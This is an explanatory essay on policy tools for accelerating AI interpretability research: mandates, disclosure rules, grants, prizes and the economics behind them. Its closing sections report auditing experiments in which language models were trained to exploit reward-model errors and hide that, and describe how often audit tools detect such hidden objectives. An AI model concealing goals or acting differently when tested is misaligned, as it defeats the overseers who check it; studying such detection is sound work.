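# How policy can speed up AI interpretability research without requiring methods that do not yet work

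## Why a young research field is hard to regulate

Interpretability research explains an AI model's behaviour by examining its internal computations. It is needed because nobody writes the procedure by which, for example, a chatbot summarises a contract. Engineers choose an architecture and training data, and an automatic process then adjusts billions of numbers until the outputs are good. Researchers have to discover afterwards what procedure those numbers carry out, much as biologists discover how an organism works. The field is young. Systematic work began in the mid-2010s for image models and only around 2021 for large language models, the kind behind chatbots.

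Governments would benefit if interpretability research succeeded. A regulator who wants to know whether a model would deceive its users or help somebody build a weapon mostly has to give it tasks and read its responses. Examining the model's internal workings would be a valuable second check. But a law that requires such an inspection has to specify the procedure and what result counts as a pass, and nobody can yet define either.

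The United States already faces a version of this problem. In December 2026, the White House and six companies, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, set deadlines under an accord on AI safety (Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). The companies are to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, before the January deadlines for control standards (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The accord is also nonbinding (Political Wire, 2026, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*).

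### What an inspector would look at

A language model asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas will answer Austin. The answer alone doesn't show how the model reached it. The model may have memorized the answer to that question in training, or it may have worked out the state first and then its capital. Researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, examined the inside of a model to find out. *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an April 2025 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes the result.

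A model computes many intermediate numbers, called activations, as it processes an input. A single artificial neuron usually responds to unrelated words and ideas, so researchers use sparse autoencoders to find combinations of neurons that each track one recognisable concept. They call such a combination a feature, and a group of features that act on one another a circuit. In the Dallas case, the model takes two steps. The "Dallas" feature becomes active first, and a circuit for "located within" then activates a "Texas" feature. Next, "Texas" and "capital" together activate "Austin".

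A safety test raises the same problem as the geography question. When a model passes, the regulator can't tell from the transcript whether it behaves well in general or only when it detects a test. Amodei compares asking a model whether it is deceptive to asking a suspected terrorist whether he is one. The answer may be informative, but you wouldn't rely on it.

Interpretability research still has far to go. Anthropic found over 30 million features in a mid-sized model, Claude 3 Sonnet, but Amodei thinks even a small model may hold a billion concepts or more, in which case the features found would be around 3% of the total. When he wrote his essay, researchers had traced only a small number of circuits, by hand, of the millions thought to exist. Some experts doubt the whole approach. *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), a guest commentary AI Frontiers published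 a month after the essay, blames a flawed founding assumption for what it regards as years of failure.

### The argument against a mandate

A law could require inspection in two ways. A *method mandate* requires a named technique or device. For example, every developer might have to run a sparse autoencoder on its model before release and file the output. An *outcome standard* sets a required result and lets developers choose how to reach it. It might require a developer to find nine out of ten flaws that an outside team has planted in a copy of the model. If no existing technology can meet the standard, so that industry must develop one, the policy is *technology-forcing*.

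In the long run, Amodei hopes for an "MRI for AI", a scan that would reliably detect tendencies to lie or seek power, and weaknesses in safeguards. In April 2025 he expected it within five to ten years, and Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. But he opposed requiring companies to perform such scans, "at least at this stage", because "it's not even clear what a prospective law should ask companies to do".

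The field's history supports the case against requiring particular methods. AI Frontiers reports that in March 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind announced they were giving lower priority to sparse autoencoders, until then their leading approach. A 2024 law requiring the most promising technique would have bound companies to a method that a major laboratory was giving lower priority a year later.

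In a footnote to the essay, Amodei says he wants interpretability to work like an exam the student has never seen. If developers train a model directly on the scan's results, the model may learn to produce clean scans, and the scan is no longer independent evidence. Even consulting the scan too often during one training run leaks information. His advice is meant for researchers, but it also applies to legislation, because a pass mark set in law would give every company a commercial reason to train its models to pass the scan.

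Instead of a mandate, he proposed a *disclosure rule*. Developers would have to publish their safety and security practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release, but could choose those practices themselves. Companies could then learn from one another, and outsiders could see which were behaving more responsibly. However, a company that does no interpretability work could comply by reporting that it does none, so the rule would put pressure on companies only if customers, staff or investors care about what they disclose.

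Amodei's other proposal for governments was to restrict sales of advanced chips to China through *export controls*, which are legal limits on selling a technology abroad. He thought well-enforced controls could give democracies a lead of one or two years, and that they could use part of it to let interpretability mature before building the most powerful systems. Someone would still have to choose to slow down, though, and in another footnote Amodei was sceptical that companies would, given the money at stake.

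### Paying for the research instead

That list does not include public money. The fullest attempt to add it is *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*, a memo for US federal policymakers that the Federation of American Scientists published on 10 June 2025. Matteo Pistillo, a governance researcher at the AI evaluation organisation Apollo Research, wrote it during the federation's AI Safety Policy Entrepreneurship Fellowship.

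Pistillo first proposes that the White House name interpretability a "strategic priority" in its national plan for AI research, that the budget office tell agencies to align their requests with the plan, and that Congress appropriate the money. Agencies such as the National Science Foundation could then spend it through many instruments, which fall into two groups.

*Push funding* is money paid before the work is done, whatever the result. The standard form is the *grant*, which an agency awards on the basis of a proposal. A *compute grant* gives researchers computing time instead of cash. This matters for interpretability because its experiments run on large models, but computing time is of little use without permission to look inside the model. *AI Dominance Requires Interpretability and Standards for Transparency and Security* (Bau, McGrath and colleagues, 2025) argues that American developers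 block the access interpretability needs, and points to the National Deep Inference Fabric, a shared infrastructure, as a secure way to provide it. A research *tax credit* cuts a company's tax bill by a share of what it spends on a stated activity. It counts as push funding because the company receives it for the spending, whether or not the research leads to a discovery.

*Pull funding* is money paid only when someone delivers a stated result. A *prize* goes to whoever meets a published goal first or best. An *advance market commitment*, or AMC, is a binding promise to buy a future product that meets a set specification, or to subsidise its purchase. Pistillo also suggests that agencies act as a *buyer of first resort*, the first customer for interpretability tools that private firms are not yet ready to buy.

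Failed research under a grant costs the government money, but under a prize the contestants bear the loss. A grant committee needs to recognise good people and sensible plans in advance, while the sponsor of a prize or an advance market commitment has to describe success precisely enough that a stranger could check it. This is nearly the same task that a legislator drafting a mandate cannot do.

Pistillo's remaining recommendations are harder to classify. In a *research agreement*, a government body and a company or laboratory contract to work on a problem together, each contributing staff, data or access. Pistillo proposes that the partners attack models used in national security work to find weaknesses, then use interpretability to fix them. A *procurement preference* gives certain products an advantage in purchases the government would make anyway. Under his proposal, agencies would count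 not knowing how a system works internally as part of its cost, so a more interpretable competing system could win at a somewhat higher price.

That preference requires a ranking of systems by how interpretable they are, and Pistillo acknowledges that defining one is currently difficult. He thinks company disclosures might not provide enough information to build it, and that even starting on standard metrics is "potentially premature". His proposed tax credit for businesses that adopt interpretable AI has the same problem. Incentives are gentler than mandates, but several of them also depend on a way to measure interpretability that does not yet exist.

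In *Catalytic Regulation*, Yonathan Arbel (2026), a law professor at the University of Alabama, makes a broader case for incentives. He argues that rewards are politically feasible where mandates are not, and that they can produce the knowledge a later mandate would need. "We do not yet have the three-point seat belt for AI," he writes. He answers the objection that AI companies are already rich enough by pointing to the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which gave American drug companies a tax credit for work on rare diseases. Those companies were not short of money either, but the credit changed what they spent additional funds on. By his account, OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to a safety team and delivered 1% to 2%.

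Arbel recognises that auditors may struggle to tell safety research from ordinary product development. He replies that his proposal includes audits, and that companies have no reason to devise elaborate schemes to divert a modest subsidy. The second point is not very reassuring, because a company doesn't need an elaborate scheme to relabel work it already planned to do.

### From disclosure to binding tests

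By the summer of 2026 Amodei had changed his mind about how far the law should go. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order asking companies to give the government early access to their models. The review was voluntary, and the final text shortened it from 90 days to 30, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026). Eight days later Amodei published *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which called for "more serious and binding regulation".

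Amodei does not think the earlier position was a mistake. He argues that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the dangers would take, so detailed rules would probably have missed them, and disclosure was a way to gather evidence for better rules later. Anthropic therefore supported transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois. The evidence of risk has since grown stronger, above all because of the hacking abilities of Anthropic's own model Claude Mythos Preview. Amodei now wants regulation similar to that for aircraft. Qualified third parties would test the largest models for dangers in four areas: cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block the release of a model that failed.

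Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposes duties for any developer whose models take more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train and which either earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research. The developer would publish a risk report at least every six months. An independent evaluator would receive the unredacted report and access to the developer's most capable models, and would publish a review that lists any disagreements. A developer that failed to run the required evaluations would face civil penalties.

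The framework does not require interpretability. Developers must establish how dangerous a model is, but they may do so with behavioural tests alone. This is consistent with the 2025 argument, because Amodei had become more confident that the risks exist, but not more confident in any particular way of looking for them. He still warns against fixed checklists, and says from Anthropic's experience with its own voluntary rules that requirements of little value can easily take up 95% of the compliance effort. It is therefore unclear whether binding tests would speed up interpretability. They would if evaluators stopped accepting good behaviour under test as proof of safety, since developers would then need other evidence. Otherwise, a company could comply with the law for years without examining how its models work internally.

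The *Safety & Security Chapter* of the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary means of complying with the AI Act, commits signatories to "state of the art" risk management without setting a fixed definition of the term. It describes choosing the most effective methods as an evolving challenge and welcomes alternatives that achieve equal or better safety more efficiently.

Binding tests have opponents in Washington. The investor David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, calls the idea "a DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences. According to Fortune (2026), he told followers that models would queue for approval while China adopted no such constraints. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of seeking strict rules to entrench its own position. Amodei's earlier advice deserves some of the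 same caution, since he wrote in 2025 that Anthropic would try to gain a commercial advantage from interpretability.

The framework also proposes a *safe harbor*, a legal or contractual promise not to punish specified good-faith conduct. Anthropic wants one for developers who share defensive research and records of successful attacks on their models. Outside researchers might also want one, because probing a model for flaws can breach the company's terms of use.

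### What different kinds of evidence can settle

Nobody has yet tried most of these policies on interpretability, so the case for each rests on indirect evidence. Economic models help identify the conditions a policy depends on. A prize, for example, requires a judge who can verify that a contestant has earned it. Experiments are needed to test whether interpretability meets such conditions. The most direct are auditing games, in which one team plants a hidden flaw in a model and other teams try to find it. Anthropic ran one in which several teams found the flaw, some with the help of interpretability tools. Teams can be scored because the planted flaw is known, but it may be easier to find than one that arose by accident in training.

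Past laws show what regulation does in practice, but they usually governed industries with better measuring instruments than interpretability has. An inspector can measure the pollutants from an exhaust pipe, but there is no comparable way to measure a model's honesty. Comparing companies before and after a disclosure rule shows whether their conduct changed, though other pressures often changed in the same years, so the rule may not be the cause. Studies of research funding can test the effect of money fairly by comparing scientists who narrowly won a grant with those who narrowly missed one. However, these studies tend to count papers and patents, and a much-cited method may still fail to find a dangerous flaw.

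Experiments on contests can isolate the effect of a reward by assigning it at random, but they typically use tasks far shorter than a research programme. Purchase commitments are too rare for statistical analysis. Their circumstances differ, and a commitment may owe much of its success to a product that was nearly ready when the promise was made. The evidence on safe harbors is mostly court cases, company policies and surveys of researchers. These sources record threats and worries well enough, but court files don't show the studies that researchers decided not to begin.

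## Economic models: what each policy tool needs in order to work

Suppose a company spends $5 million working out how to detect a hidden goal inside a language model, then publishes the method. Its rivals can read the paper and use the method the next day without paying for the research. The economist Kenneth Arrow described this problem in 1962, and *Intellectual Property* (Gallini and Scotchmer, 2002) illustrates it with a handheld computer. The inventor pays to develop the idea and make the machines, while a rival who copies it pays only to make the machines. This puts the inventor at a disadvantage, so they may decide not to invest. Economists call benefits that reach people who did not pay for them *spillovers*.

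Secrecy is only a partial remedy, because scientists can take what they learned on a project to a rival, or become rivals themselves, a problem Pakes and Nitzan study in *Optimum Contracts for Research Personnel*. Secrecy would also be bad for safety, because a method that finds dangerous flaws does the most good when every developer uses it. Some of the benefit also goes to people outside the industry. If an inspection stops a model from helping with a cyberattack, the would-be victims gain, and most of them never bought anything from the developer.

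### What developers gain for themselves

Interpretability is a mixed case, because developers profit from some of it. Moreira Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, argue that large firms hold back from adopting AI because they can't measure or manage its risks. They express the value of an AI investment to a cautious buyer as

RAV = E(X) − λσ(X)

where RAV is the risk-adjusted value, E(X) is the average return, σ(X) is how widely the return might vary, and λ is how much the buyer dislikes that variation. To take invented numbers, an investment with an average return of $10 million, a spread of $4 million and a λ of 1.5 is worth $4 million to the buyer. If an interpretability tool halved the spread, the value would rise to $7 million with no change in the average return, and the developer could charge for part of the difference. Moreira Tomei and colleagues report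 that some AI suppliers already promise to cover customers' losses without limit in order to keep up sales.

However, the average return in this formula is the buyer's own, so it leaves out harm to anyone else unless someone adds it. Developers therefore have good commercial reasons to study the faults their customers notice, and much weaker ones to study rare disasters that would mostly hurt other people. A general subsidy for interpretability would pay for a lot of work that companies already intend to do. The case for public money is stronger for methods that rivals could freely copy and for work on flaws that customers wouldn't pay to remove.

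Arrow leaned towards direct government financing because everyone can then use the results. Gallini and Scotchmer point out, however, that the spillover argument explains why inventors need some incentive but doesn't show which kind.

### Patents, prizes and contracts

*The Economics of Invention Incentives* (Wright, 1983) compares prizes with patents and research contracts. A *patent* gives an inventor the exclusive right to sell an invention for a fixed period. Under a research contract, much like a grant, the funder chooses a researcher and pays for the work. Gallini and Scotchmer credit Wright with the first formal analysis of how the choice among these tools depends on what the researcher knows and the funder doesn't.

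If a government knew the cost and value of every possible project, it could choose the best ones, pay for them on delivery out of general taxes, and do without patents. Patents become useful when the government knows less than firms do, because a firm that expects its reward from the market has to judge for itself whether an invention is worth making, and loses its own money if it judges badly. But a patent holder can charge a monopoly price, which shuts out some people who would benefit. This is a serious problem for a safety inspection, which the public wants even the poorest developer to use.

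Challenge Works (2026), an organisation that designs and runs prizes and so has a stake in the comparison, summarises when each tool works best in Wright's model. Prizes are better than patents when the funder has a good idea of what the invention is worth to society. Both are better than contracts when the cost of the research is uncertain, while contracts suit predictable work. Prizes do best on problems of moderate difficulty, where capable researchers are scarce. Wright also accounts for wasteful racing, in which rival teams duplicate work, hide interim findings and together spend more than the solution is worth. This waste grows if the prize is too large, but a prize that is too small attracts no entrants.

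Interpretability meets only some of these conditions. Research costs are uncertain and capable researchers are scarce, both of which favour a prize. But a government can't easily say what a method is worth before anyone knows which flaws it will detect.

The relevant knowledge may also be spread across several organizations. Gallini and Scotchmer describe two firms considering the same project. One could do it cheaply but doubts its value, while the other has reason to think it valuable but faces high costs. Neither invests, although a single firm that knew both facts would. Patents, prizes and simple auctions all fail to combine the two pieces of knowledge. In interpretability, the low-cost firm might be a laboratory with its own large model, and the other might be a university group with a promising method but no model to try it on.

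### Who carries the risk

Brennan, Macauley and Whitefoot (2011), in *Prizes or Patents for Technology Procurement*, sort the tools by how precisely the funder can describe what it wants and how much of the risk it should share. They favour a prize when the funder can describe its need but not the technology that would meet it. The need has to be exact enough to yield clear "victory conditions", so that contestants know what they must achieve and have no cause to sue over who won. The Ansari X Prize, for example, offered $10 million for flying a person to an altitude of 100 kilometres twice within two weeks. "Understand a language model" is too vague to serve as a victory condition.

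Their treatment of risk starts from an inventor who is unsure of both revenue and cost. The variance of the inventor's profit, a measure of how unpredictable it is, is

σ²(profit) = σ²(revenue) + σ²(cost) − 2rσ(revenue)σ(cost)

where r is the correlation between revenue and cost. Say revenue has a spread of $4 million, cost has a spread of $3 million, and the two are unrelated. The variance is then 16 + 9 = 25. A reward that fixed the revenue in advance would cut it to 9. The contestant would still bear the uncertainty about cost, along with the chance of losing, and a small university group may be unable to afford either. A grant covers the cost as well.

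A grant recipient could, in Gallini and Scotchmer's phrase, "take the money and run". The US National Institutes of Health pays research costs as they arise and does not withhold the money when a project fails. Researchers still have a reason to do the work because future grants depend on past success. A grant therefore works somewhat like a prize for earlier research. This incentive should be weaker in a young field, where many applicants have little past success to judge.

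Some models favour combining policy tools. In work that Gallini and Scotchmer review, the best arrangement when firms differ in efficiency is a menu of fixed fees and prizes. Each firm's choice from the menu reveals how efficient it is. Che, Iossa and Rey (2020), in *Prizes versus Contracts as Incentives for Innovation*, consider a funder who can't observe research effort and also needs somebody to carry out the resulting idea. Their best scheme relies mainly on the follow-on contract, with cash as a supplement. The contract award favours the inventor when the idea is valuable enough and handicaps the inventor otherwise. A government could imitate this by giving the inventor of a good inspection method an advantage in bidding to inspect the AI models it buys, provided it can tell that the method is good.

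### The work nobody can measure

American critics of basing teachers' pay on their pupils' test scores said teachers would drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity and writing. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) shows when such critics are right. It cites a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who gave her geography students answers to the statewide tests in 1989 to improve her own rating.

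Their proof uses the example of a home renovation. The contractor divides attention between work the homeowner can measure, such as finishing on time, and work the homeowner can't, such as care over details. The homeowner pays a fixed sum plus a bonus for measured performance. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that both kinds of attention are equally tiring, and that a renovation done with no care is worthless. Any bonus for punctuality, however small, then draws all the contractor's attention to punctuality, which makes the renovation worthless. Without a bonus, the contractor is still willing to do a moderate amount of work and doesn't mind how the homeowner divides it. The best contract therefore has no bonus, even if the contractor is indifferent to risk.

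In interpretability, the measurable part might be the share of planted flaws that a method finds. It is harder to measure whether the method's explanation of the model is true and whether it would find flaws that nobody planted. A prize based only on the share of planted flaws found is like the punctuality bonus, and a grant or salary is like the fixed sum.

The contractor is an extreme case. In a more general version, with m for the measured task and u for the unmeasured one, the best bonus rises and falls with

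Bₘ − Bᵤ × (Cₘᵤ / Cᵤᵤ)

Bₘ and Bᵤ are the values of a little more work on the measured and unmeasured tasks. Cₘᵤ is how much harder one task becomes as the worker does more of the other, and Cᵤᵤ is how quickly the unmeasured task becomes harder as the worker does more of it. Suppose Bₘ is 4 and Bᵤ is 6. If the tasks compete and the ratio Cₘᵤ/Cᵤᵤ is 0.5, the expression equals 1 and the bonus should be small. If each task makes the other easier and the ratio is −0.5, the expression equals 7 and the bonus should be large.

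The argument over prizes for interpretability depends on whether that ratio is positive or negative. A team that raises its score by building a better general tool will probably also understand the model better. But a team can also raise its score by learning the habits of the people who plant the flaws, which teaches it nothing new about the model.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also find that an employer should put the easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another. A government could follow this principle by offering a prize for making a known technique cheaper to run on a large model, and grants for finding out whether the technique's explanations are correct.

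Galasso, Mitchell and Virág (2018), in *A theory of grand innovation prizes*, suggest a different remedy, in which the sponsor pays cash for the measurable target and lets the winner keep the patent, so that the market rewards qualities the prize rules left out. This is sensible if the omitted quality is ease of use, which customers notice, but it helps less if it is the truth of an explanation, which customers can't check any better than the sponsor can.

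### When a sham pays better than the real thing

Besides neglecting what the sponsor fails to measure, contestants might submit something that doesn't work. A hypothetical example shows how much this matters.

A sponsor offers $10 million for a method that detects hidden flaws. The only contestant can develop either a real method or a sham one that produces convincing but wrong explanations. The real method costs $0.8 million to develop and succeeds 10% of the time. The sham costs $0.1 million and fools the judges 15% of the time.

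| Route | Expected reward | Cost | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real method | 10% × $10 million = $1.0 million | $0.8 million | $0.2 million |
| Sham method | 15% × $10 million = $1.5 million | $0.1 million | $1.4 million |

The sham is worth seven times as much to the contestant as the real method. If q is the chance that the sham fools the judges, its expected gain is 10q − 0.1 million dollars. The real method's expected gain is 0.2 million dollars, so the sham pays better whenever q is above 3%.

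Raising the reward to $20 million doesn't help, because the real method then gains $1.2 million and the sham $2.9 million, which widens the sham's lead from $1.2 million to $1.7 million. A larger reward favours the sham as long as the sham fools the judges more often than the real method succeeds. Better judging would help. If two panels each had a 15% chance of being wrong, and their mistakes were independent, the sham would pass both only 2.25% of the time and the real method would pay better. But if both panels used the same kind of planted flaw, they would tend to make the same mistake, and the second would add little.

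The contestant doesn't have to be dishonest. Researchers can sincerely believe a wrong explanation, and a reward that is easier to win with wrong explanations will still go mostly to people who have them. A legal pass mark gives developers the same choice, except that the reward is permission to sell the model instead of $10 million. A grant removes the need to fool a judge at the end, but an applicant could take $0.8 million, do $0.1 million of work, and keep the difference.

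### When silence reveals bad news

Disclosure rules appear to need less from the government, since customers and investors do the judging. An argument that economists call *unraveling* implies that the rules may not even be necessary. Grossman (1981) and Milgrom (1981) each published a version, Milgrom's in *Good News and Bad News*.

Suppose five developers have models with safety scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and each can prove its own score. If nobody publishes, customers assume every model has the average score, which is 3, so the developer with a 5 gains by publishing. The average of the remaining four is 2.5, so the developer with a 4 publishes as well. The average among those that haven't published then falls to 2, so the developer with a 3 publishes, and then to 1.5, so the developer with a 2 publishes. Only the developer with a 1 is left, and customers can infer its score from its silence.

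This chain depends on several conditions, all of which are harder to meet in interpretability. Publishing must cost little, and customers must be able to trust the result and agree on what it means, which is hard without an accepted test. The developer must also know what its audience wants. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) describes how unraveling can fail when the discloser lacks that knowledge. A developer that reports finding and removing 30 hidden flaws may look diligent to one customer and alarming to another, so saying nothing can be the safer choice.

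The most important condition is that customers know the developer has inspected its model. Suppose that a model is worth 100 to customers if it is sound and nothing if it isn't, and that the two are equally likely. Half of all developers have inspected their models, and those with good results publish them. The developers who publish nothing are then the half who never inspected, whose models are worth 50 on average, and the quarter who found a problem, whose models are worth nothing. Customers can't tell these two groups apart, so they value a model from either at about 33. A developer with a bad result therefore does better by not publishing it.

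In this example, a law forcing developers to publish what they find would remove their reason to inspect. Customers would value an uninspected model at 50 and an inspected one at 100 or zero, which also averages 50, so inspection would cost the developer money and gain it nothing. When publication is voluntary, a developer that inspects can expect about 67, compared with 33 for one that doesn't.

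The example leaves out a developer's ability to fix the flaws it finds, which is a large part of the reason to inspect a model. Still, it suggests that requiring developers to publish results works only if they have some other reason to produce them. Amodei's disclosure rule would at least show which developers had inspected their models, and customers might prefer those developers if they expected them to fix the flaws.

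Penalties for withholding information may not fix this either. Dye (2017), in *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure*, models a seller who owes damages to buyers for withholding an estimate of an asset's value. The seller discloses less often as the damages or the chance of being caught increases. One plausible reason is that buyers who expect compensation will pay more for an asset whose seller stays silent. Fines paid to the state don't compensate buyers, so the result may not apply to the civil penalties Anthropic has proposed.

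### Four questions for comparing tools

The models use different mathematics but depend on much the same facts: whether the government can specify its goal, whether anyone can verify success, who has the information needed to choose well, and who bears the cost if the work fails.

| Tool | What the government must specify | Who must verify what | Whose knowledge guides the work | Who pays for failure |
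|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method mandate | A technique and a pass mark | An inspector checks that the developer used the technique and passed | The government's | Developers, and the public if the technique doesn't work |
| Outcome standard | A result | A tester measures the result | Developers' | Developers |
| Disclosure rule | What to report | Readers or auditors check that reports are true | Developers' and their customers' | Whoever funded the work |
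| Grant or compute grant | A field and a way to choose applicants | Reviewers judge plans first and results later | Reviewers' and applicants' | The funder |
| Prize | Exact winning conditions | A judge tests each entry | Contestants' | Contestants |
| Advance market commitment | A product specification and terms of purchase | A tester checks the product | Producers' | Producers |
| Safe harbor | The conduct it covers | Someone distinguishes good faith from bad | Researchers' | Whoever funded the work |

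Prizes and outcome standards both need somebody to measure the result. If the result is misjudged, a prize wastes the sponsor's money and rewards the wrong research, while a standard could put a dangerous model on the market with official approval. Grants don't need an exact target, but they depend on reviewers, and experts in the field still disagree about what good work is.

These models do not produce a general ranking of policy tools. Maurer and Scotchmer argue that one can compare ways of supporting research only within a specific setting, and each model covers only the setting its author chose. Wright's model, for instance, assumes that contestants care only about money, yet entrants to the Ansari X Prize reportedly spent ten times the purse. The research organisation Rethink Priorities found little quantitative evidence on whether prizes increase innovation. It attributes this to the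 wide gap between the prizes in economic theory and the ones sponsors run, and to the difficulty of working out what would have happened without a prize.

The numbers in an economic model must also come from outside it. In the example of the sham method, changing one invented figure from 15% to 2% would turn a harmful prize into a useful one. Only experiments on real AI models can measure how often a wrong explanation fools a competent judge.

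## Controlled tests: how reliable interpretability methods are now

To measure how often an interpretability method is right, researchers need cases where they can check its answers. They can plant a flaw in a model, as in an auditing game, or use the method to predict something measurable, such as whether a model will respond differently to a reworded question. Researchers have now run both kinds of test on the leading methods. These methods are immature in the sense that the same tool often helps in one test and makes no difference in the next, and nobody can reliably predict which will happen.

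### How the methods read activations

A *probe* is a detector for one concept that the researcher chooses in advance. Suppose the concept is flattery. The researcher collects flattering and unflattering responses, records the model's activations for each, and fits a set of weights that best separates the two groups. For a new response, the probe computes

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b

where the h's are activations, the w's are weights and b is a constant that sets the threshold. A positive score indicates flattery. Probes are cheap to run, but they detect only what somebody thought to label. A *steering vector* is a close relative that changes the model's behaviour. The researcher subtracts the activations for one prompt from those for a contrasting prompt, then adds or subtracts the difference while the model is running, which pushes it towards or away from the concept.

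A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It is a second, simpler network with two halves. The first half converts the model's activations into a much longer list of feature strengths, nearly all of them zero, and the second half tries to rebuild the activations from that list. In the standard form, training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₖ)

where h stands for the original activations, ĥ for the rebuilt ones and the f's for the feature strengths, while λ sets the penalty for using many features at once. The penalty forces the network to describe each set of activations with only a few features. Researchers, or another language model, then read the passages where a feature is strongest and give it a name. Errors can enter at both stages, because the rebuilt activations never match the originals exactly and the name is a guess.

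A *natural language autoencoder* replaces the list of features with ordinary prose. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), most of them at Anthropic, introduced it in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They start with three copies of the same language model. The first is the target, which they leave unchanged. The second, the verbalizer, receives the target's activations at one point in a text and writes a short description. The third, the reconstructor, receives only that description and tries to rebuild the activations. Training rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that make an accurate rebuild possible. The score is the fraction of variance explained:

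FVE = 1 − (squared error of the rebuilt activations) / (squared error of always guessing the average)

A score of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than guessing the average, and 1 means it is perfect. The versions in the paper scored 0.6 to 0.8.

A description can score well without being true or even readable. In some early runs, the text became gibberish as the score rose. The researchers now start by training both copies on summaries written by Claude so that they begin in plain English, but the descriptions still contain invented claims. For example, when the model read a passage about Korean historical records, one description referred to a chronicle that the passage never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a passage's general theme were more accurate than claims about details, and that claims recurring across neighbouring words were more likely to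 be true. They could check these claims against the passage, but nobody can check claims about the model's internal reasoning in the same way.

The method has still proved useful. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions repeatedly referred to a Russian-speaking user long before any Russian appeared, so the researchers suspected faulty training data. They then found training examples in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language.

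### The 2025 auditing game

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, describes the best-known test with a planted flaw. Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, a second AI system that scores the chatbot's answers. The team trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit its reward model's mistakes and to hide that it was doing so.

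They did this in two stages. First they trained the model on invented documents about a non-existent Oxford study, which listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share. Some were harmless, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes, and others were dangerous, such as a dislike of telling people to see a doctor. Then they trained the model to act on 47 of these preferences and hide the reason. To win the game, an auditor had to find the common motive behind the odd habits, not just notice the habits.

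Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three had its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and its training data, and they found the hidden objective using sparse autoencoders, behavioural tests and searches of the data. The fourth team could only exchange messages with the model and did not find the objective.

The successful teams had both the weights and the training data, so the result can't show which mattered. Later work suggests it was largely the data. According to *Natural Language Autoencoders* (Anthropic, 2026), the interpretability tools in Anthropic's earlier experiments worked by helping the auditor trace the odd behaviour back to the documents that caused it. An outside inspector might never receive a developer's training data. Even if it did, an accidental flaw may not come from any identifiable set of documents.

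### Repeating the game without the training data

In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the game with AI agents as auditors. The agents used Claude Sonnet 4.6, chosen because it had no knowledge of the original game. Agents with a natural language autoencoder found the hidden motive 12% to 15% of the time without seeing the target's training data. Agents without one succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. Sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help under any conditions. They revealed features for individual habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but not for the idea of exploiting a reward model.

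The new method made success at least four times as likely, under conditions closer to those of an outside inspection. In at least 85% of attempts, however, it missed a flaw that was known to be there. Repeating the test would help somewhat. If each run has a 13% chance of success and the runs are independent, ten runs will find the flaw at least once about 75% of the time. But a real inspector would then have ten reports, most of them wrong, and no answer key to show which, if any, was right.

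The experiment also gave the auditors help that they would not have in a real inspection. The researchers applied the autoencoder to a layer where earlier work had already located the relevant concept. Versions applied to a later layer described specific habits but never mentioned reward models. The autoencoder also began as a copy of the flawed model, so it had already learned from the invented documents, although an audit that started from a copy of a commercial model would have the same advantage. When the auditors could search the text that contained the fake study, ordinary search worked well and the autoencoder added nothing.

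The computation required is another limit. Training an autoencoder for Gemma-3-27B, a mid-sized open model from Google, took a day and a half on 16 high-end chips. Each use then generates about 500 tokens (words or word fragments) to describe one token of the target's text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to apply the autoencoder to every token of a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens, and audits of commercial models often involve longer transcripts.

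### Why planted flaws may be easier to find

One flaw planted in one model gives little evidence for a general conclusion, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 flawed models for *AuditBench*. They chose 14 hidden behaviours, including flattery, secret loyalty to a country and opposition to AI regulation. They planted each behaviour in two ways, then trained the models in two ways not to disclose it. An AI investigator could talk to each model, use one extra tool and submit ten guesses about its hidden behaviour.

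| Investigator's tools | Success rate across all models |
|---|---|
| Conversation only | 35.5% |
| Conversation, plus an assistant model that tries many text-completion prompts | 58.0% |
| Conversation, plus an assistant model that has the target write many users' messages | 53.2% |
| Conversation, plus an assistant model that tries many forced opening words | 51.6% |
| Conversation, plus steering the target towards honesty | 22.3% |

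The three best tools do not use the model's internals. Tools that read the internals or alter the activations helped mainly with models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. Among those models, the ones with weaker training against confession saw the average success rate rise from 40.2% to 46.9% with such tools. For models that had learned from example conversations, the rate stayed at about 34%. A developer could therefore make the same tool look good or useless by choosing how to train the behaviour into the model.

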